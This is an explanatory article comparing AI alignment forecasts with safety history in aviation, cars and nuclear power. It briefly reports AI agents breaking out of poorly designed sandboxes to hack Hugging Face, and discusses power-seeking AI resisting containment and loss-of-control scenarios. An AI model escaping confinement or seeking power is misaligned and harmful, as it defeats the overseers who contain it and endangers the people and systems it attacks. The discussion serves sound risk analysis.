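# Historical precedents for safety engineering keeping pace with powerful new technologies

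## What past technologies are used to estimate about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody can check what it is doing. Checking is easy when a person can read and judge a chatbot's answer, but hard when a system works for days without supervision or understands its task better than its supervisors do. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe alignment for such a system as getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

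Nobody can measure how well alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, because none has been built yet. People who want to estimate the danger therefore look to older technologies such as aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors, computer networks and spacecraft. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI safety as part of safety engineering, the discipline of finding, preventing and limiting dangerous failures in engineered systems, and looks to airplanes and nuclear power plants for general lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI policy researchers also study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints for an AI regulator, and nuclear liability law and accident reporting as models for handling AI failures.

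Forecasters use past technologies to estimate how likely AI safety work is to be good enough by the time it is needed. They count how often safety work on those technologies was good enough in time, much as an insurer estimates a new driver's risk by counting how many drivers of the same age and experience crashed within a year. The past cases taken as similar enough to predict a new one are called the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. Forecasters of AI have only a handful of technologies to count, and these differ far more than an insurer's many thousands of drivers do, so the estimate depends heavily on which technologies they include.

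### The unstated term in estimates of AI risk

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely, even among people who build the systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) collected several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10–20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a less specific outcome than extinction.

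Each of these figures combines several guesses, including one about expected alignment progress, meaning how much better a person assumes alignment methods will be by the time AI could cause a catastrophe. Optimists expect alignment work to be good enough by then, and pessimists do not. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, left open how much progress to expect. Axios reported that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

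Even careful arguments can hide this term. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. People become able to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
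4. Some deployed systems seek power with very costly results.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. Of his six premises, the one about difficulty contains an implicit forecast of alignment research, because how hard it is to build a safe system depends on the methods engineers have when they build it, and the argument allows until 2070 for those methods to be developed. The more progress someone expects from that research, the lower the probability they will give the premise. Two people may therefore think they disagree about the nature of AI when they disagree about the future of alignment research.

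The chance that alignment methods will suffice in time can greatly affect an estimate of catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical example, two people disagree only about that chance. For simplicity, both assume that a catastrophe can happen only if those methods fall short.

| Assumption | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI able to cause a catastrophe | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment methods suffice in time | 90% | 30% |
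| If they fall short, a catastrophe follows | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting risk | 4% | 28% |

The optimist multiplies 0.8 by 0.1 by 0.5, and the pessimist multiplies 0.8 by 0.7 by 0.5. The pessimist's risk is seven times as large, and would be whatever values they shared for the other two factors, since those multiply both results equally. A ten-point error also makes a larger proportional difference to the optimist's result. If the optimist's 90% should have been 80%, the risk doubles from 4% to 8%, while the same error by the pessimist raises the risk only from 28% to 32%. So an optimist who relies on history needs evidence that safety work fails about one time in ten rather than two in ten, not just that it usually succeeds.

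Some forecasters state how their estimates of AI risk vary with safety effort. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. At the companies' current level of effort, his estimate is 20%. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives a wider range, from a 7% risk of AI takeover under the most determined of five plans to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Both writers treat alignment progress as depending largely on how hard people try, so a precedent in which governments forced manufacturers to work on safety may be a poor guide to a field in which governments do not.

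News about alignment research has also substantially changed some estimates of AI risk. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the lower figure assumes no further progress, and that Dalrymple thinks current models are more aligned than expected. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has long been among the field's most worried researchers, told Fortune that new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

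These forecasts are informed opinions, and a reader has little to check them against. Alexander is more hopeful than most specialists, but admits this is probably because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. Historical precedents are appealing because they offer a check outside the forecaster's own judgement.

### Who cites which precedent

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared AI to airliners in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, saying that "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" had made airliners safe and that AI was in the same situation. Digital Watch's conference summary, *Steering the future of AI*, reports him making the comparison with aircraft again. Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. According to the summary in Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*,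 defects in these fields may appear too late, failures can happen faster than people can react, and an adversary may find the one case the designers missed.

Joshua Achiam, who has headed mission alignment at OpenAI, draws on professional engineering in general rather than any single technology. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Achiam's 2021 view that success will come from adopting "safety best practices that are common in other professional engineering fields". Achiam had in mind hundreds of pages of documentation specifying behaviours and acceptable error tolerances. Byrnes objects that a bridge designer can write down exactly what a bridge must do, but nobody could do the same for an AI that founds and runs a company in a business nobody has yet invented. Byrnes still considers the old practices, above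 all a deep understanding of how the system works, the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, but he disagrees with Achiam about whether anyone knows how to apply them to AI.

Nuclear and aviation engineers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers have taken up the idea since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that their alignment safety cases diverge significantly from the established method and rarely give enough weight to its purpose of managing hazards throughout a system's life. If that is right, the good record of safety cases in other industries is weak evidence about how well they will work for AI.

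Past achievements are also used to estimate how hard alignment will be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger uses a chart by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment could be as hard as building the steam engine, running the Apollo moon programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and that the steam engine would be the right comparison if the only remaining task were to train away bad behaviour people can easily detect. He argues that developers have not yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves, so the evidence so far does not rule out Apollo-level difficulty.

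None of these people thinks a precedent settles the matter. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question "Yes" and write that analogies apply only "in narrow ways". They grant that AI has an advantage over nuclear reactors, because developers who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they add that nobody is near that level of understanding. Kraus points out that people can usually answer one analogy with another. When Yudkowsky and Soares list the ways superintelligence would be worse than nuclear weapons, a critic can reply that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives and AI from fairly harmless chat assistants.

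### What it means for safety to keep pace

Some of the dispute arises because "safety kept pace" can mean three different things. It can mean that harm per use fell, so that one flight, one mile of driving or one year of running a reactor became less dangerous. It can mean that total harm fell, so that fewer people were hurt each year. Or it can mean that the technology became safe before it caused a loss that people could not accept or could not recover from.

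Harm per use and total harm can move in opposite directions. If engineers halve the deaths per journey while the number of journeys triples, deaths rise by half. A passenger deciding whether to board cares about harm per use, and a health ministry cares more about the total.

Neither measure gives warning of a rare, very large accident, as nuclear power shows. The first reactors had serious built-in weaknesses, which engineers added safety devices to control. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) recounts that these devices generally worked well until exceptional circumstances defeated them at Chernobyl in 1986. Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), notes that reactors of the Chernobyl design ran for many operation-years before one exploded. If minor accidents per reactor-year had fallen steadily throughout that time, an inspector in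 1985 who looked at harm per use would have correctly reported a success. The technology would still have failed the test of having no intolerable disaster first.

Whether a disaster is tolerable depends on who bears it. Chernobyl was a catastrophe for the people around it, but engineers elsewhere could study it and build differently, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of exploded power plants in general. They believe humanity would have no such second chance with superintelligence. LeCun cites aviation as a precedent for AI safety, but an editor's note that TIME added to his interview says thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made today's airliners safe. Those deaths came in separate accidents, and the industry survived each one and could learn from it. Aviation is therefore good evidence that patient engineering reduces harm per use, but it bears on the pessimists' fear only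 if AI failures are also small enough for people to survive.

### Five questions to put to a precedent

How much a past technology should change expectations of alignment progress depends on the conditions under which engineers made it safe. Five questions cover the conditions that matter most for AI.

1. Could people survive the failures? Trial and error works only if somebody is left to run the next trial. Pessimists think superintelligence is a critical try, an attempt whose failure rules out any further attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, told Transformer the opposite: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

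2. Did lessons carry over to the next design? A long safety record says most about a product that hardly changes. Engineers build each space probe for a new mission, which leaves room for something new to go wrong. For AI, the doubt is whether methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

3. Was there an intelligent opponent? Carlsmith observes that the damage from a plane crash or a meltdown is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, as a human attacker does in computer security.

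4. How long did safety take? LeCun speaks of decades for airliners. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI. He puts a 25% chance on less than three years.

5. Who had to apply the safety measures, and who made them do it? A remedy protects nobody while manufacturers leave it out. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation. By Russell's reckoning, which Transformer reports, they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

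## Aviation: accidents that taught engineers how to build safe airliners

### LeCun's comparison with the jet airliner

Yann LeCun argues for optimism about AI partly by objecting to how pessimists describe the danger. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he took Yudkowsky to be predicting that people will switch on a superintelligent system and it will immediately take over the world. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping it does not blow up, which no sensible engineer would do. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, a long list of imagined AI disasters is poor evidence about what competent designers will achieve.

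LeCun also expects engineers to have years to work out how to make human-level AI safe. At a July 2025 conference, which Digital Watch transcribed, he predicted that it will arrive gradually, after systems about as clever as a rat or a cat. Unlike today's language models, the eventual systems would be built so that people could give them an objective and a set of guardrails, and they would be unable to break those guardrails. LeCun admitted that nobody yet knows how to design guardrails that rule out everything dangerous, but he considers the problem solvable. He put the chance of an AI system harming at least some people at about the chance that "the next jetliner you fly on will blow up".

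LeCun has since gone further. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. By then he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue his alternative to language models. He had not changed his mind after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have confined the agents. An air-accident investigator similarly looks for the defective part so that somebody can fix it.

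The comparison leaves out regulation as well as the thousands of deaths that TIME's editors pointed out. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, who interviewed LeCun on stage in 2025, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries and AI has almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and government approval, and that chatbots don't need them because they can do little harm. His answer doesn't cover general-purpose agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which fit neither category.

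### How much safer flying became

US commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, about one in every 290 flights from New York to London would end in a fatal accident.

The best long-run figures come from Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, who estimates the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the latest estimates in 2024.

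| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years. Someone who boarded one flight a day at the 2018–2022 risk would fly for more than 37,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. Boeing's yearly count of jet accidents also shows that flying became safer. FlightGlobal quotes a Boeing vice-president describing a "nearly 80% decline in fatal accidents" over the two decades to 2022.

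Results for single years are much less regular. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, compared with 54 in 2024, seven of them fatal. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) attributes the increase to two accidents, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad, which killed 241 people on board, and the collision of an American regional jet with an army helicopter near Washington. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that counts differently, found that fatal accidents fell from ten to four, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. The two counts moved in opposite directions because fatal accidents are now so rare that a few of them, or a different definition, can reverse a year's result. IATA's average for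 2021–2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, is a better guide than any single year.

Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, but the risk per boarding fell by a larger factor, so total harm also fell. The deadliest accident so far, a 1977 runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife, killed 583 people but did not threaten the industry's survival.

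### The Comet

Much of this improvement came from a routine that follows every serious accident. Investigators recover the wreckage and look for a specific cause. Engineers change the part responsible, or airlines change the procedure. Regulators then require the change on every aircraft of the same type, so a single investigation can protect thousands of aircraft.

The routine depends on finding the right cause, as crashes of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, showed. The Comet entered service in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, and the inquiry blamed the weather. In January 1954 another broke up off the Italian island of Elba, and the airline stopped its Comet flights. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers modified everything they could think of that might have led to the crash, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later a third Comet broke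 up near Naples. The three crashes killed 99 people.

The British government then grounded the Comet until investigators could find the cause. The navy raised much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed. At Farnborough, government engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore open from the corner of one of the cabin's openings. The Elba wreckage had a similar fatigue crack. Each flight had stretched the pressurised cabin slightly, and the stress was greatest at the corners of the squarish windows and hatches.

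De Havilland had tested the cabin for this kind of weakness, but the sociologist John Downer (2017) explains in *The Aviation Paradox* that the pressure tests missed it because they did not reproduce some important conditions of real flight. The company first overloaded a test section to prove its strength, which stretched the metal at the corners and happened to make it more resistant to fatigue. It then ran the fatigue test on the same section, so the metal it tested was tougher than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

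Later airliners have rounded windows, and manufacturers now use separate fuselages for strength and fatigue tests. De Havilland's competitors could apply both lessons without losing an aircraft of their own. The ten weeks after the Elba crash are just as instructive, because skilled engineers made many changes in good faith and none of them addressed the actual fault.

### Recorders, crews and near misses

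Investigators of the Comet crashes had no record of what happened on board. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had sat on a panel discussing the crashes, proposed in 1954 that every airliner carry a crash-proof recorder in the cockpit. Regulators gradually made recorders compulsory, which gave investigators evidence even from crashes that left no survivors.

The recordings showed that crews had often crashed aircraft that were working well enough to land. In December 1978 the captain of a United Airlines jet near Portland, Oregon, became so absorbed in a landing-gear fault that the aircraft ran out of fuel. Other crew members had noticed the fuel running low but did not press him about it. Ten people died. United responded with training, now called crew resource management, in which junior officers practise challenging the captain and captains practise listening. In 1989 an engine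 on another United jet disintegrated and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain, Al Haynes, gave the training much of the credit.

Airlines also began to learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

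The United States set up a national system for confidential safety reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of their own mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so the system gives the industry many more chances to learn about hazards before they cause deaths.

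### Downer's three conditions

Other industries also investigate their accidents, but few are as safe as aviation. Downer argues that investigation works in aviation because of two other conditions. The first is service experience, the record of how a design has performed in real use. Airlines fly large numbers of similar jets almost continuously, so faults too rare for any test to reveal eventually appear. The second is what Downer calls design stability, which means changing a design so little that its past record still predicts how it will perform. He says manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years.

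Each condition depends on the others. Lessons from accidents tend to be specific, such as the shape of a window or the spacing of rivets, and many become useless once the design changes. Even in a stable design, rare faults don't appear until the aircraft have flown a lot. An industry with a stable design and long experience that never investigated crashes could predict its accident rate accurately but would have no way to lower it.

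Downer argues that regulators also judge new airliners this way. In his account, the FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones, although officially it establishes reliability through tests and calculations. Manufacturers adopt new technology slowly to keep that assumption sound. Fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals, and lightweight composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but airliner makers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Downer concludes that the industry learned to make one kind of aircraft extremely reliable, and that anyone with a fundamentally different design, as Concorde's makers had, must start almost from the beginning.

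Even a familiar design can fail in ways engineers don't expect. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts that engineers already knew the skin of some early 737s tended to crack, but believed the cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. If a crack did burst open, metal straps dividing the skin into ten-inch squares were supposed to limit the tear to a small flap. But salt water had crept between the layers of metal, corroding them and forcing them apart, and fatigue cracks had spread along the rivets until the skin gave way all at once.

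Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable but false engineering belief. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow named a normal accident, in which several trivial faults combine in a way nobody could have foreseen. Investigators learn little from a combination that will probably never recur, but discovering a false belief protects every aircraft designed around it. Aviation's success therefore depended partly on the kind of accidents it had. For AI, the equivalent would be a failure that exposed a mistaken assumption behind many models, rather than a one-off fault in a single model.

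Downer's account does not explain the whole record. He notes that modern jetliners rarely crash because of unreliable equipment, so much of the remaining risk, and of the scope for reducing it, lies with crews, weather and air traffic control, where design stability contributes less. Manufacturers also give innovation more credit than he does. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the falling accident rate to the new technology in each generation of aircraft as well as to continuous small improvements. Downer cites Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as radical, but he answers that this only shows how conservative the industry's idea of radical change is. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can call any successful innovation modest. The narrower claim, that a long record is good evidence only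 about designs that closely resemble the one that produced it, does not depend on that argument.

### How safety slipped at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, the company added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew struggled to counter it until the aircraft hit the sea. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people, and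 regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. In the United States it stayed grounded for twenty months.

Design stability was part of the problem. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as a familiar 737, because airlines could then avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never perfectly define a light modification. A manufacturer can therefore rely on an older aircraft's good record when seeking approval for one that differs in an important way. The industry also learned too slowly. It knew roughly what had gone wrong after the first crash, but the same fault caused a second fatal crash five months later.

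In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an optional emergency exit. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to it were empty. Early evidence suggested that the four bolts holding the plug were missing, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, confirmed this in 2025. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and had not put the bolts back. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

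Downer found the incident alarming because its cause was so ordinary. When a manufacturer is responsible for a modern airliner's failure, the cause is almost always something that expert tests and models missed, but engineers have known how to secure a bolt for as long as there have been aircraft. Downer thinks the missing bolts and the avoidable design faults in the MAX support reports that Boeing's managers had come to value financial results over engineering judgement. The practices that make airliners exceptionally safe are expensive, hard to justify with numbers and impossible for a regulator to enforce completely, so they depend on managers who understand why they matter.

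Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases, and the long-run accident rate has not turned upward. But he also expects the effects of bad decisions to appear slowly, so good statistics today partly reflect choices managers made decades ago. The process of learning from accidents also shows signs of strain. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions IATA's concern about continuing delays in completing accident investigations worldwide. Other airlines and manufacturers cannot act on a cause until investigators publish it.

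### What airliners imply for alignment

If alignment develops as airliner safety did, developers will find and correct the causes of failures one at a time, and after some decades serious failures will be so rare that most users never think about them. The strongest part of LeCun's argument is that aviation shows engineers can make a complicated machine extremely reliable without foreseeing every fault. However, AI development may not allow decades for this process.

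The precedent gives much less reason for confidence in the first system of a new kind. LeCun's comparison is with a modern jetliner, whose basic design has generations of service behind it. The first jet airliner was the Comet, and of the first twenty or so built, three broke up in the air within two years of entering service. De Havilland's engineers were neither careless nor ignorant, and they had tested the aircraft before it carried passengers. Someone estimating the risk from the first superintelligent system should therefore give the early Comet at least as much weight as a modern Boeing or Airbus.

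LeCun's own plans make it harder for him to argue that AI will improve in small steps, with each system more like a new version of an old aircraft than like the Comet. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his Seoul appearance, reports him as saying that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model's behaviour completely, and that future systems should check safety constraints before they act. A better architecture may well be safer in the end, but by Downer's reasoning, years of experience with language models would be only partly relevant to it, just as experience with propeller airliners had not prepared de Havilland for a jet that flew much higher and needed far more cabin pressure.

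An AI developer can correct a model and replace every copy on its own servers within days, while airlines may need months or years to modify a fleet. But an undetected flaw spreads just as fast, and a hurried correction can miss the cause, as the changes made after the Elba crash did.

The door plug failure also makes LeCun's remark that the recent AI incidents were totally preventable less reassuring. If the sandboxes were as badly designed as he believes, the failure at OpenAI was more like the missing bolts than the hidden fatigue in the Comet's cabin. Airliners became as reliable as they are today because their makers learned from faults that good practice had not caught, and a company cannot learn much in that way until it follows good practice. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, is more worried than LeCun but also cites aviation. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*,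 a Hürriyet Daily News summary of his Atlantic article, reports that he called on AI companies to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, and argued that they are not yet taking safety nearly seriously enough.

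## Cars: remedies adopted long after they were known

When investigators find the cause of an air crash, regulators can usually make every airline act on it. Road safety had no similar process for most of its history. Engineers knew how to prevent many deaths years before carmakers, governments and drivers adopted the remedies. Driving in the United States is now far safer than it was a century ago, but well over a million people died before most of those remedies came into use. The history of cars therefore supports a middle view of AI, in which safety work succeeds, but late and after great harm.

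### A falling death rate and a rising death toll

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists US road deaths for every year since 1900.

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 48 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1930 | 206 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 302 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 458 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
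| 1960 | 719 | 36,399 | 5.06 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2011 | 2,946 | 32,479 | 1.10 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

From 1920 to 1972, deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 83%, but annual deaths more than quadrupled because Americans were driving 26 times as far. Annual deaths have stayed below their 1972 peak ever since, although Americans now drive more than two and a half times as far as they did then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of American cars. Its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles.

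Seat belts and other modern crash protection contributed almost nothing to the early fall in the death rate. Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that they saved 115 lives in 1960. Better roads, traffic signals, stronger brakes and more experienced drivers probably explain much of the early fall. The death rate can therefore improve for decades while the most effective remedies go largely unused.

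The death rate sometimes rose, as it did from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Annual deaths climbed by 40% in those five years, to almost 51,000. FHWA's yearly counts add up to nearly 1.6 million deaths before the first federal safety standards for cars took effect in January 1968.

### What changed the industry

By the 1950s researchers understood that much of the harm in a crash comes from a second collision, when the people inside the car hit its interior. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot, studied people who lived through falls from great heights and found that the body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out. John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested this on himself in 1954 by riding a rocket sled in a harness, reaching 632 miles an hour and stopping in less than two seconds. American cars of the time had hard dashboards, rigid steering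 columns that could crush a driver's chest, and usually no seat belts.

Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts for its 1956 models. Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Carmakers preferred to blame careless drivers for crashes, and so did many safety campaigners.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that manufacturers knew how to build less deadly cars but spent money on styling instead. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. The scandal helped supporters of regulation, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The act let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars and required manufacturers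 to tell owners about safety defects. Since 1974 manufacturers have also had to repair those defects for free.

Kahane finds that safety features had little effect before the federal standards, and that their effect grew steadily once cars that met the standards began to replace older ones. Regulation accounts for only part of this, because manufacturers sometimes fitted a feature before they had to. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute 63% of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019 to federal requirements and 37% to voluntary adoption. That split depends on assumptions about what companies would have done without the rules.

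Crash-test ratings later gave manufacturers a commercial reason to do more than the law required. NHTSA started its ratings programme in 1978, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, started its own in 1995. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), a study by three IIHS researchers, estimates that improvements made in response to the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The study compared death rates in cars with good ratings and cars with worse ones. The figure needs some caution because the comparison mostly didn't adjust for who was driving and the institute was assessing its own work.

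In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the outer edge of the front, on the driver's side. Some manufacturers responded by strengthening only that side, a weakness in testing that anyone who evaluates AI models will recognize. In 2017 the institute added a test for the passenger's side.

### The seat belt, from invention to use

Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had previously designed ejection seats, developed the modern three-point belt in 1959. One strap crosses the lap and another crosses the chest, and the wearer can fasten both with one hand. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design. The 1968 American standards required belts in new cars, and a later rule required three-point belts in the outer front seats from the 1974 model year.

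Most Americans left their seat belts unfastened. The government required 1974 models to have a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement in October 1974. The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970, but no American state did so until New York in 1984, 25 years after Bohlin invented the three-point belt. Only about one American in seven wore a belt at that time.

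Other states soon followed New York, partly because carmakers lobbied for seat-belt laws. The federal transport department had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic belts, but had promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws.

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety features saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988, the largest increase in the period he studied. He attributes the increase to the new laws, which led millions of people to start using equipment that was already in their cars.

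Seat belt use reached 86% in 2012. In 2024, observed belt use among front-seat occupants was 92.3% in urban areas and 89.2% in rural ones, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities*. About half of the people killed in passenger vehicles that year were not wearing a belt.

### Counting the lives saved

Nobody can observe a death that a seat belt prevented, so Kahane had to infer the number. He used NHTSA studies that compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a feature became available. To see how the method works, take 1,000 unbelted drivers who died in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology:

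1. Steering columns that absorb energy reduce deaths in such crashes by 12.1%, leaving 879.
2. Three-point belts reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, leaving 510.
3. Airbags reduce those by 25.3%, leaving 381.

The three features together save 619 of the 1,000. Kahane ran this calculation in reverse. He began with the actual deaths and removed the features one at a time, newest first, to estimate how many more people would have died without them. The total from 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved.

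NHTSA's more recent *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019. About 40,000 of those were in 2019, more than died on American roads that year. Schumacher and colleagues note that seat belts accounted for about half of that year's lives saved.

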